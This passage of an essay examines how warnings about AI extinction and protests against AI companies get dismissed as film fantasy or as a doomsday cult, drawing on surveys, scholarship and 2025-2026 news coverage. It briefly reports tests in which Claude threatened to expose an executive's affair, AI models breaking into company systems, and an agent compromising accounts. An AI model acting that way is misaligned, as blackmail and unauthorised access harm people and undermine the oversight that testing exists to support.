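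Hou and colleagues called the result for loss of human control inconclusive, because they compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. Setting them beside the people who read neutral articles gives a different impression:

| Average change after reading | Four groups with neutral articles | Group with texts about danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society | +0.05 to +0.13 | −0.40 |
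| Confidence in safety testing | +0.13 to +0.27 | −0.32 |
| Concern about loss of control | −0.75 to −0.29 | −0.14 |

Concern about loss of control fell in every group, probably because the questions after the reading were more extreme. One was whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI. Concern fell least among people who had read about danger. All five groups began at almost the same level, so the frightening texts probably raised concern compared with neutral ones, although the researchers did not make this comparison in their analysis.

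The story about Claude could have come from a film, but the texts about danger still made readers warier on average. This is somewhat encouraging for campaigners. However, the readers saw three texts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the one that most resembles a film. They also received $16.50 for finishing the task, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test, so the results may not apply to a passer-by who looks at a placard for a few seconds.

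None of these experiments varied whether a warning mentioned a film, which is what Piper and skluug disagree about. A direct test would give everyone the same warning but describe the danger to some people as "much as in *The Terminator*", to others as "nothing like *The Terminator*", and to the rest without a comparison. Participants would then rate separately how likely the danger seems and how sensible the speaker sounds, since a comparison could raise one rating and lower the other. Including some engineers and officials would show whether they react differently from everyone else.

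### "Science fiction" and "hoax" in 2026

Several warnings came from inside the AI industry in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces the alarm largely to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers and governments to cooperate in pacing the technology.

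Franzen was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. He could make that point without a film image, but VentureBeat illustrated the article with an AI-generated picture of a robot staring at knives.

Other critics attacked the warnings as stories. Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry. Messer (2026) wrote in *The death of humanity* that everyone selling this story "is selling you something".

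People who call a warning science fiction accuse the speaker of confusing a story with reality, which a sincere person can do, while people who call it a hoax accuse the speaker of knowing that it is false. Wennerberg quoted the technology critic Paris Marx, who came close to making both accusations by describing apocalypse scenarios as a "science fictional storyline" intended to hype AI companies' products.

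Protesters can answer the charge of marketing more easily than the charge of fantasy. A hunger striker has nothing to sell, and a researcher who resigns gives up a salary, so their actions are hard to explain as marketing. But these sacrifices show only that people believe what they are saying, not that the danger is real. An onlooker who already considers the danger imaginary may find that belief more worrying than a sales pitch.

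Some critics of AI think little of these activists, as Wennerberg saw at a talk about Marx's new book. The audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction and people who oppose data centres have so little to do with each other. This was one audience, and it had come to hear a critic who rejects the extinction scenarios.

Wennerberg partly blamed the way experts deliver their warnings. Hubinger mentioned the possible end of humanity in the tone of a "fun little factoid". Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, put the chance that AI would disrupt ordinary life within a year at perhaps 20%, with death and enslavement among the possible reasons, but he added dry qualifications. People used to seeing scientists in films warn that the world is about to end may expect more alarm and conclude that the speaker doesn't mean it. Stop AI at least avoids that problem by stating on its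 posters that AI will kill everyone.

Some of the argument that autumn had little to do with films or labels. After the psychologist Steven Pinker gave reasons why AI might not be so dangerous, Alexander (2026) called his public writing on the subject dishonourable in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker (2026) then distinguished AI safety from "AI doom" in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. With that distinction, a sceptic could support work on making AI safer while rejecting predictions of extinction.

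Coverage of a real incident would better test how strongly film images shape what reporters write. In the summer of 2026, AI models got into real companies' computer systems during tests. Reporters had actual events to describe, and the models had no bodies. If the coverage was still full of Skynet and HAL, the images must be very hard to avoid. If reporters treated the break-ins like any other hack, they may use film images mainly when they have nothing more concrete to show. Counting the film references in those reports, and in the reports on September's extinction warnings, would help decide between these explanations.

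## Where does the charge of a doomsday cult come from, and how well does it hold?

Some critics compare warnings about AI to religion rather than film, usually to millenarian movements. Millenarianism is the belief that an upheaval will soon transform the world completely and that a group of faithful people will enjoy what follows. The name refers to the thousand years that Christ will rule on earth, according to the Book of Revelation. Scholars now use it for movements in many religions and for some political movements.

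An English example, the Panacea Society, began in 1919, when Mabel Barltrop and three followers declared that Barltrop was the daughter of God. Wealthy single women and widows bought houses in Bedford to be near her and the Garden of Eden, which they believed was in the town. They campaigned for the bishops of England to open a sealed box of prophecies, but the bishops ignored them. The last member died in 2012, having waited most of her life for Jesus to return. Geraci and Robinson (2019) tell this story in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* because the society's trustees later founded a centre for research on such movements. In 2018 the centre held a conference on AI and the apocalypse in a marquee on the society's lawn.

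The encyclopedia article *Millenarism* defines millenarian movements by the salvation they expect, which is imminent, total, final, earthly and shared by a chosen group. Believers tend to see history as a war between themselves and everyone else. Most movements have a charismatic leader and demand intense commitment, and many set a date for the end. A movement can break up when the date passes without incident, but some movements postpone the end or decide that it has already happened in a spiritual sense. In nineteenth-century Andalusia, millenarian revolts failed and then broke out again about every ten years.

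"Cult" is a vaguer and ruder word than "millenarian". In everyday use it suggests a closed group that controls its members and may harm them. Most millenarian movements are loose and short-lived, according to the same article, so a movement could hold every millenarian belief without being a cult in that sense.

### Geraci and the promise of paradise

The comparison between AI and the apocalypse began with people who were looking forward to AI. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in popular science books about robots and AI: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the hope that people would live there in purified bodies.

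In the main books, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would copy their minds into machines, live forever and bring back the dead as simulations. Technological progress makes paradise inevitable in these books, as God's plan does in Revelation. Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest".

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, argued that such promises deserve public debate, whether or not the predictions are plausible, because they influence how people think about AI and what they fund. Geraci's comparison was therefore not an argument that the predictions are false. Geraci also thought that novelists helped spread these ideas. Even unflattering stories, such as Charles Stross's about selfish and domineering machines, made the promises more familiar to readers.

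By 2019, Geraci and Robinson were also using "apocalypse" in its popular sense, the end of the world, and noted that many people had come to think about AI in terms of human extinction. The word "apocalyptic" can therefore describe both Kurzweil, who wants superhuman machines to arrive, and a protester outside an AI company who wants nobody to build them.

### TESCREAL

In 2023 the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru proposed a much wider label, TESCREAL. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, expands the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements hope to transform humanity through technology, to reason more rigorously about doing good, or to protect the far future. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the pair wanted to explain what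 motivates the attempt to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what human minds can.

In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres called the bundle a "secular religion" and compared the moment when AI surpasses people to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. Torres grew up evangelical, lost that faith, took up transhumanism and then left that too. This experience is useful, but Torres is a self-described "ardent apostate" and not a neutral witness.

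In Torres's view, people who fear that AI will kill everyone and people who want to build it as fast as possible belong to the same religion and disagree about how the world ends. The doomsday cult label therefore applies to AI companies at least as much as to their opponents.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL label is polemical and ignores parts of AI's history that don't fit it. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan asked whether the label tells us anything. Brennan objected to sharing a category with the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people who work on AI safety think AI could kill everyone or make them immortal. Brennan conceded some resemblance between the camps, writing that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind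 of Lutheran."

### Andreessen's "apocalypse cult"

Andreessen made the cult charge in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words on the website of his investment firm, a16z. He wrote it because of what he called a "hysterical freakout" in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023).

Andreessen's essay borrows a distinction economists draw from the history of Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal drink. Andreessen counts people paid to study AI risk among the bootleggers. To explain many of the sincere believers, he says that AI risk has become a cult, and he names the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family as earlier Californian examples.

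Andreessen's main evidence is a definition of millenarianism from Wikipedia, to which he added comments in square brackets. According to the definition, believers think only dramatic events can change the world and expect to be rewarded in the purified world that follows. He gave AI bans and air strikes on data centres as the dramatic events.

But he inserted "prevent AI" where the definition has believers wanting to "change the world". That is nearly the opposite, since the people he describes want to stop a transformation. The purified world in his version is one with AI bans, which would look much like the world of 2023. He also mentioned a "full panoply of cult behaviors", but his examples are opinions and policy demands. He didn't accuse anyone of cutting members off from their families or taking their savings.

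In 2023, Andreessen used the charge to argue against new restrictions on AI, writing that the cult's "extreme beliefs should not determine the future of laws and society". He went further in April 2026, on the day of an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Religion News Service, he posted a photograph of Charles Manson and wrote that people who preach for an "apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence.

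Political writers had used religious language this way before. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) notes that liberals have described rivals on the left and right in millenarian terms to make them look like fanatics.

### Critics with other complaints

Some critics use religious language about AI without making Andreessen's charge. In September 2026 Lennard described "millenarian narratives" about AI, but she was writing about the heads of AI companies. She complained that such stories are useful when the public is turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. The writer Adam Becker, whom Religion News Service quoted in another article, argued that people who predict destruction by superintelligence serve the same interests as people who expect it to solve every problem. Both critics want more regulation of the companies, or at least less deference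 to them, so they are unlikely allies for Andreessen.

Ball wrote that people treated Stephen Hawking's "prophecies" about AI with "guru-like gravitas". But he mainly criticized an industry that cultivates a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and interviewers who don't question it. He thought the men had probably come to believe the myth themselves.

In November 2026, Pinker quoted the AI Futures Project's scenario of extinction by biological weapons and pointed out that the group had once considered 2027 the most likely year, which was then six weeks away. His complaint is about a prediction, so a forecaster can answer it without discussing religion.

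The closest thing to a description of group behaviour is in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), by the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio. He compared a conference about artificial general intelligence to a church service for someone else's faith. He noticed that people who raised doubts apologised and insisted that they were not sceptics, which seemed to make others trust them more. But he also wrote that the community is "not full of cynics and frauds" and described its members as well-meaning professionals. These are one visitor's impressions, and people at most specialist conferences also learn which doubts make them unpopular.

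People who build AI have made these comparisons easier. National Catholic Reporter observed that Silicon Valley's language about AI is becoming more religious.

### Which marks fit?

The marks of a millenarian movement fit warnings about extinction unevenly:

| Mark | Warnings that AI could end humanity |
|---|---|
| The end is near | Fits many of them |
| The change is total | Fits |
| The faithful survive | Doesn't fit, since AI would kill the campaigners too |
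| Paradise follows | Fits only people who also expect safe AI to bring a utopia |
| The outcome is fixed in advance | Doesn't fit people who campaign to prevent it |
| A charismatic prophet leads | Fits in part |
| Dates pass and move | Fits some forecasts |
| Members commit totally | Fits some activists |
| Humanity divides into saints and enemies | Fits poorly |

Andreessen's charge holds least well in the rows on survival and a fixed outcome. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology includes historical determinism in its definition of apocalyptic belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but he also says that "only law can prevent extinction", so he does not think extinction is inevitable.

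Scholars use the term "avertive" millenarians for those who believe that people can avoid a catastrophe if they respond in the right way, as CenSAMM explains. *Millenarism* also mentions movements that expect a catastrophe without redemption, or redemption without a catastrophe. If millenarianism includes all of these, much of the campaign against advanced AI fits well enough. But the category is then so wide that it could include anyone who urgently warns of a preventable disaster.

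Ruby Thelot's essay *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) has the same difficulty. It divides millenarian stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. One example of the rescue stage is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids are real, so a warning can fit the template and still be correct.

Thelot also had to combine two groups' beliefs to find all six stages in AI. The prophecy comes from enthusiasts, who promise that AI will free people from their bodies, and the threat to survival comes from their critics' fears. Some people have held both beliefs. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the arrival of superhuman AI would be good and that people should help bring it about. A marcher who only wants the companies to stop need not believe any of that.

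Yudkowsky is also the obvious candidate for a prophet, since many of the best-organised activists got their arguments from him, but so did his opponents. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people in the field interested in artificial general intelligence and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky has little of the control expected of a cult leader if his readers went on to start the companies he wants to shut down.

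The two sides also socialize with each other, which believers in a war between saints and enemies might not do. Brennan has friends at Anthropic and other friends who consider the company part of the problem, and described parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Outsiders may find this stranger than a cult, but it also shows how small and close this social world is, which probably makes the charge of a cult more believable.

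The comparison with a doomsday cult is strongest for people who give dates. When the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, the team's median estimates for the arrival of general AI ranged from 2028 to 2032. After readers took the title as a prediction, the team added a note at the top explaining the estimates. Yudkowsky refuses to give dates. A forecaster who moves a date is not necessarily behaving like a disappointed believer, since weather forecasters revise their forecasts daily. The revisions would look more like failed prophecy if the dates only ever moved later, and only after they had passed.

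### Does sounding like a prophecy make a warning false?

Even if the doomsday cult label fit perfectly, that would not show that the warnings are wrong. Thelot concluded from the similarities that "the warnings are of less concern in the making of policy". This is the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from rather than because of the evidence.

The origin of a belief can still be weak evidence about whether it is true. If people enjoy stories about the end of the world, some will believe in one whether or not there is any danger. How much this matters depends on how often true warnings also sound like prophecy. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning has a 10% chance of being true, and that 90% of false warnings sound like prophecy, compared with 60% of true ones. Its prophetic tone should then lower the chance that it is true from 10% to about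 7%. To lower that chance to 1%, a prophetic tone would have to be eleven times as common among false warnings as among true ones. That seems unlikely, because anyone who describes a real danger to all of humanity will sound rather like a prophet.

Past failed predictions are better evidence for the charge than tone is. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium, leaves most religious predictions aside and looks at technology. It begins after the First World War, when many serious people thought that another war would destroy civilisation. Later generations expected the end to come from radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution or nuclear winter.

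Landau-Taylor describes a common pattern. Intellectuals show that a disaster is possible in principle, then some of them argue on much weaker grounds that it will happen soon. Journalists and film-makers drop the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, even though nobody has refuted the original argument. He concludes that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, but that nobody should accept one with a missing step just because it comes with graphs and famous names.

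This record should make people suspicious of confident predictions with a date a few years away. It is weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous, as Landau-Taylor's own examples partly show. Industrial pollution and damage to the ozone layer became less threatening after governments required cleaner technology and manufacturers replaced the chemicals responsible. If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning will look foolish afterwards. The fear of a "cobalt bomb" that would cover the planet in fallout came to nothing partly because nobody built one, whereas several companies are openly trying to build superhuman AI. The writers who feared air power in the 1930s were wrong that it would end civilisation, but bombers did destroy cities, and about 7% of Europe's population died in the war that followed.

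Using past survival as evidence is also a problem, because anyone alive to check a prediction of human extinction will find that it hasn't come true. This doesn't apply to most of Landau-Taylor's examples, though. If worldwide famine had ended civilisation in the 1970s, some people would have survived to confirm it.

**Evidence that people can check.** Andreessen objected that the warnings contain no testable hypothesis. Nobody can test a prediction of human extinction in advance, but researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to it, such as whether an AI deceives people or works against them to protect itself. Anthropic's experiments in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair were tests of this kind, and the results could have been reassuring. The Panacea Society had no comparable evidence to offer the bishops. Experts disagree about how far such results support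 a prediction of extinction.

The people warning about AI disagree about how great the danger is, and members of a sect would be more likely to agree. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Pinker, the blogger Scott Alexander has given estimates between one in five and one in three, without a date. Yudkowsky says that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Landau-Taylor would give these numbers little weight, since he thinks we learn nothing by collecting researchers' guesses about when superhuman AI will arrive. If he is right, confident predictions that AI is harmless are no better informed.

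**Supporters outside any movement.** In 2023, as Lennard recounted, hundreds of researchers, academics, investors and heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many of them compete with one another or disagree about nearly everything else. Their signatures make it hard to attribute the concern to one closed group, though they don't prove that the risk is real, and Lennard suspected the executives' motives. Andreessen's explanation in 2023 was that the cult had "pulled in" some industry experts. But if signing a warning makes someone a member, no signatory can count as evidence against the charge, which makes it unfalsifiable, the same fault Andreessen had found in the warnings.

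It is reasonable to compare some beliefs about AI, especially the hopeful ones, to religion, but there is little evidence for the accusation that campaigners belong to a cult.

### Does the public see a cult?

Investors, journalists, academics and former insiders make these comparisons. None of them measured what the public thinks of people who campaign about AI risk, so their essays cannot show whether a passer-by would think of a cult. The surveys of what people associate with AI don't help much either, because their questions were about the machines, not the campaigners.

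Andreessen's own writing is some evidence that the idea was not widespread. In 2023 he wrote that the cult was obvious to everyone in the Bay Area "but probably not outside of it", and he was surprised that more people did not see the pattern. He was guessing, but his guess is more credible because he had every reason to say that the public agreed with him. The idea may have spread since, particularly after April 2026.

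The polls also give reason to doubt the charge. People usually call a group a cult when its beliefs seem bizarre to outsiders, but plenty of Americans already think it likely that AI or an act of God will end the human race. Many onlookers may therefore not find it odd when a protester predicts the end of the world. If they do find a protester cultish, it is more likely because of the protester's commitment, since most people who expect extinction still go to work and vote based on the cost of living.

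The cult charge discredits the people who warn about AI, whereas a comparison with film discredits the warning itself. Andreessen used both in the same essay. He first wrote that AI is not the killer robots "you see in the movies", and then used the cult charge to explain why apparently intelligent people believed otherwise. A real incident might change the mind of someone who dismisses the danger as a film plot, but someone who thinks that the campaigners belong to a cult has a ready explanation for whatever they do. That person can take a hunger strike as fanaticism, a calm manner as a sign that the group has learned to look respectable, and a famous supporter as another recruit.

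The two comparisons can also have opposite effects. Salvaggio thought that lawmakers and journalists found warnings about existential risk persuasive because the warnings confirmed what decades of science fiction had taught them to expect. A lawmaker persuaded this way could still be unwilling to be photographed with protesters holding placards.

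## Are radical AI protests in fact read as film fantasy or as a cult?

Far more people see a protest in the news than on the street, so public opinion of it depends partly on how reporters describe it. Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee introduced the term "protest paradigm" in a 1984 study of Hong Kong newspapers. The term now refers to a routine in which journalists focus on whatever is odd or disorderly about a protest, rely on the police and other officials for their account, and say little about its cause.

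Communication researchers often sort news coverage of protests into four kinds of story. Riot stories focus on violence and damage, confrontation stories on clashes with the police, and spectacle stories on costumes and stunts. Debate stories explain what the protesters want. One report can mix all four.

Danielle Kilgo and Summer Harlow found that Texas newspapers were more dismissive of protests against anti-Black racism than of protests about health or the environment. Michael Boyle, Douglas McLeod and Cory Armstrong found that a group's tactics influenced newspaper coverage more than its goals did. If the same is true of AI protests, a blockade of an AI company should get worse coverage than a rally with the same goals.

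Coverage of this kind can change opinions. In an experiment McLeod and Benjamin Detenber published in 1999, people watched one of three television reports about an anarchist protest. The more the report favoured the authorities, the more critical viewers were of the protesters and the less critical they were of the police.

There is a third possibility besides film fantasy and the doomsday cult. If reporters cover AI protests the way they cover other protests, readers will mostly see the stereotype of an activist, which would be much the same in coverage of a protest against whaling.

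### The first hunger strikes and the OpenAI lockdown

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he was taking vitamins and electrolytes but no calories, and quoted his call for the company's managers, directors and employees to stop "their reckless actions". Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Remmelt (2025) posted Trazzi's statement on an online forum under the title *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Like Reichstadter, Trazzi described the situation as an emergency.

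The Standard quoted Reichstadter on what he wanted and why, so its article on his hunger strike outside an office is mainly a debate story, though reporters could easily have made the strike a spectacle.

Trazzi told Transformer that Gandhi's fasts had inspired him, and that a brief PauseAI protest he had attended was too easy to ignore. A reader who thinks of Gandhi will see someone who suffers to shame the powerful, which is a flattering image of the protester and comes from history rather than science fiction.

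Trazzi ended his hunger strike after a week and Reichstadter ended his after 30 days. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, a post announcing a 22-minute documentary about the protest, Trazzi mentioned coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and support from DeepMind employees. He offered the film as a reply to someone who had doubted that the strike would do any good. But a list of outlets shows only that the strike got attention, and Trazzi was judging his own protest.

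In November 2025, OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown. Transformer reported that the authorities and the company's security staff had warned of a threat, allegedly from a senior member of Stop AI. The article's opening paragraph included statements from Stop AI and PauseAI condemning all violence.

The article treated the incident as a security threat and then discussed what it meant for a movement that wanted to grow. It quoted the writer Anton Leicht, who opposes building a mass movement and warned that reasonable organisations would become associated with "perceived crackpot protesters". Leicht was worried about a stereotype of activists that can apply to any cause and doesn't imply that they belong to a cult or got their ideas from films.

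### T-shirts and marching robots

On Friday 18 September 2026, ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, demonstrators marched outside the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the AI race. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, was the most hostile report. It described "a small but vocal contingent" and put "protests" in quotation marks. Five days later, Welborn (2026) passed the story on to readers of HotAir, another conservative site, under the same title.

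The accusation in that headline is that somebody staged the panic, with the T-shirts and robots as evidence. Matching T-shirts show that the march had organisers, as nearly every march does, but not that the marchers were insincere. Still, an opponent could point to advice, quoted in Transformer, that the writer Erik Hoel gave AI safety advocates in 2023. He told them to learn from climate activists what works, "which is basically panic, lobbying, and outrage". Hoel wanted to alarm people about a danger he believed in, but a reader who doubts the danger may not see much difference between that and staging a panic.

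The headline used the marching robots to suggest a stunt rather than to joke about *The Terminator*, which would have been easy for a hostile writer. Eastman did mention the marchers' "apocalyptic predictions", which is closer to the doomsday frame. But the opening of the article does not describe a prophet or believers, and its main charge is fakery.

### The blockade and the second hunger strike

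Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in the largest public offering on record. More than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters, and police arrested about four of them for blocking the front doors. One was Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI who had gone on hunger strike the year before.

The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED opened its report, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), with the arrests, as the protest paradigm would predict. But it went straight on to the protesters' worries, which ranged from a financial bubble to laboratories relying on models they can't control. It also explained their main demand, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.

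KQED named Coxon among the demonstrators and showed David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, addressing them. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026), a report for the local Fox station, described the crowd as "AI researchers and community members". These descriptions present the protesters as people with relevant knowledge or as neighbours, which works against both the activist stereotype and the cult charge.

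The news agency AFP took the headline of its report *'We don't want to die'* (Digital Journal, 2026) from a protester's words. The report said that around a hundred people had protested in the rain against the race toward more powerful AI. The quotation is about extinction, but it is hard to see as cultish because nearly everyone shares the wish.

Coverage on the local news site Mission Local did use doomsday language, but to describe the company. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that the demonstrators were reminding the public that Anthropic "had invoked the end of the world" on its way to a fortune. Pho also noted that the company's paperwork for investors warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This makes it harder to mock the placards or call the protesters doomsday believers, because a company worth about a trillion dollars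 told its investors something similar.

A separate protest was held that morning outside the Nasdaq building in New York, where Anthropic's executives were ringing the opening bell. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) listed groups that campaign on climate, housing, AIDS and Palestinian rights, and described signs reading "Stop Tech Oligarchs" and "Freeze AI". *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reported at least four arrests there and the protesters' argument that pension funds would end up holding the shares when the AI bubble burst. Some protesters also objected to the American military's use of Claude in the war with Iran.

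Someone who saw only the New York coverage would learn that people oppose AI companies because of pensions and war. The older picture of ordinary people paying for bankers' mistakes would help that reader make sense of the protest, while the science-fiction schema and the doomsday frame would not.

Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the Anthropic building. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) listed the eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. For example, Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or stop all AI development and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. A ratified treaty or government action to halt recursive self-improvement would also end the strike.

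Callender's other four conditions for stopping did not depend on persuading anyone. He would stop if his health fell past certain thresholds, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, if somebody produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or if he found a better use of his time.

TechSpot was amused by that list, which offered plenty of material for portraying an eccentric, but it noted "in fairness" that Anthropic's prospectus contained much the same warning, and it called the conditions about health and infrastructure "pretty sensible". It also explained instrumental convergence, the argument behind the label. The label would also mention a real incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts on four services.

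*A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), published on the technology site Gizmodo, is similarly plain. It describes a small staged scene on Thanksgiving Day, when Callender and several supporters sat around a table with empty plates. Gizmodo illustrated the article with a photograph of Dario Amodei rather than a robot.

Tom's Hardware used more threatening wording. Its headline, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026), went on to say that the protester "threatens" to continue for more than 40 days and to "target" OpenAI next. Both verbs are common in headlines, and Callender was deliberately applying pressure. But someone skimming the headline could think a company was in danger, when the only person at risk was Callender.

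In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) described AI safety as "a movement about the apocalypse" and found a gap between its members' sense of urgency and their willingness to take drastic measures. Pho was asking why these people did so little, whereas doomsday cults are usually criticized because their members' beliefs lead them to do too much.

### Readings in a small sample

The table sorts nine of these reports by how their headlines, summaries and opening paragraphs interpret the event. The sample is illustrative and can't show how common each interpretation is, and another person might classify some of the reports differently.

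| Event | Report | Main reading | Other readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | The San Francisco Standard | Demands | None |
| OpenAI lockdown, November 2025 | Transformer | Security threat | None |
| San Francisco march, September 2026 | Eastman (hostile) | Staged panic | Doomsday |
| Anthropic blockade, November 2026 | KQED | Demands | Disorder |
| Anthropic blockade, November 2026 | Digital Journal, from AFP | Demands | None |
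| Anthropic blockade, November 2026 | Pho | Demands | Disorder; doomsday, about the company |
| Anthropic hunger strike, November 2026 | Davis | Demands | None |
| Anthropic hunger strike, November 2026 | Ferreira | Demands | Threat |
| Anthropic hunger strike, November 2026 | Pho | Debate about tactics | Doomsday |

None of these writers compared the protesters' warnings with a film, and none called the protesters a cult. Three used doomsday language, one of them about Anthropic. The most common approach was to report the demands plainly, which is better treatment than campaigners would expect from the protest paradigm.

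The sample probably makes the coverage look less hostile than it was. Most of the reports come from San Francisco outlets or technology sites, whose readers know what Anthropic is and may work there. The only hostile report is about the September march. The sample includes no British tabloids, which Cave and colleagues found often used the T-800, and no television comedy or social media, where jokes about Skynet would be most likely. Finding no film references in nine reports is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, though it does show that journalists can cover a protest about human extinction without them.

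### Climate activists and the "doomsday cult"

Hostile writers who wanted a comparison in 2026 chose the climate movement. In *The ship may have sailed on nonviolence*, Worrall (2026) introduced readers of Watts Up With That, a site that disputes mainstream climate science, to the "Human Extinction Radicals" fighting AI. The article's summary was "Climate activism is so 2025", as though the same people had changed causes. A careless reader could take the "Human Extinction Radicals" label to mean that these activists want human extinction, when they want to prevent it.

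The closest these outlets come to the cult charge is an editorial that the conservative site Issues & Insights published on 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon resigned. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) discusses his warning alongside quotations attributed to the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass starvation in 1970. The "cult" in the headline is everyone who has predicted a disaster that the editors don't believe in, a group that existed long before AI and has no leader or membership.

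The editorial also shortens a quotation from Coxon, which makes his warning read as a prophecy. Coxon had written that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a claim about his colleagues' views that reporters could check by asking them. The quotation at the top of the editorial leaves out the colleagues, so Coxon himself says that AI can kill us all by the end of the decade.

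These three hostile pieces rely more on the activist stereotype than on film images, and they attach the doomsday image to that stereotype. However, they are only three pieces, all from the American right, and a site devoted to attacking climate science would probably compare any new protest to climate protest. Critics on the left seem to prefer a different comparison. Paris Marx wrote of a "science fictional storyline" and Ball of a story imposed by the industry, but both were discussing the warnings rather than a protest. The full cult charge came from an investor in AI companies. Perhaps each group of critics chooses an image that its readers already dislike.

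The comparison with climate protest is also partly accurate. On 5 December 2026, Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull The Plug UK marched in London over AI. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that hundreds of people joined what the organisers called the March Against The Machines. Despite the name, the figures at the front were giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg rather than machines. Climate groups had also been part of the crowd outside the Nasdaq. A reporter who mentions Extinction Rebellion may therefore be describing who was there rather than fitting unfamiliar protesters into a familiar category.

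Mills also reported that about 1,000 people joined a PauseAI rally on 21 November. If so, the movement is growing and its overlap with climate groups is becoming easier to see.

Some campaigners fear that overlap because it could make AI a partisan issue. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US who began his career in environmental policy, told Transformer that climate change had become politically polarised in the United States and that his movement must avoid the same result "at all costs". Americans do not yet divide clearly by party over AI, and many trust neither party on it. Reminding people of *The Terminator* might make the danger seem silly to some in both parties, but being associated with Extinction Rebellion could lose the campaign almost all of one party's voters, including those who are worried about AI.

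### Attacks, and the people blamed for them

Two attacks in 2026 gave opponents a reason to connect warnings about AI with violence. After one of them, the April attack on Sam Altman's home, Andreessen blamed the preachers of an "apocalypse cult". Stop AI and PauseAI had publicly condemned all violence five months earlier, after the OpenAI lockdown. Andreessen's reasoning would also apply to many other people who warn about existential risk, including Anthropic's lawyers, who put such a warning in the company's prospectus.

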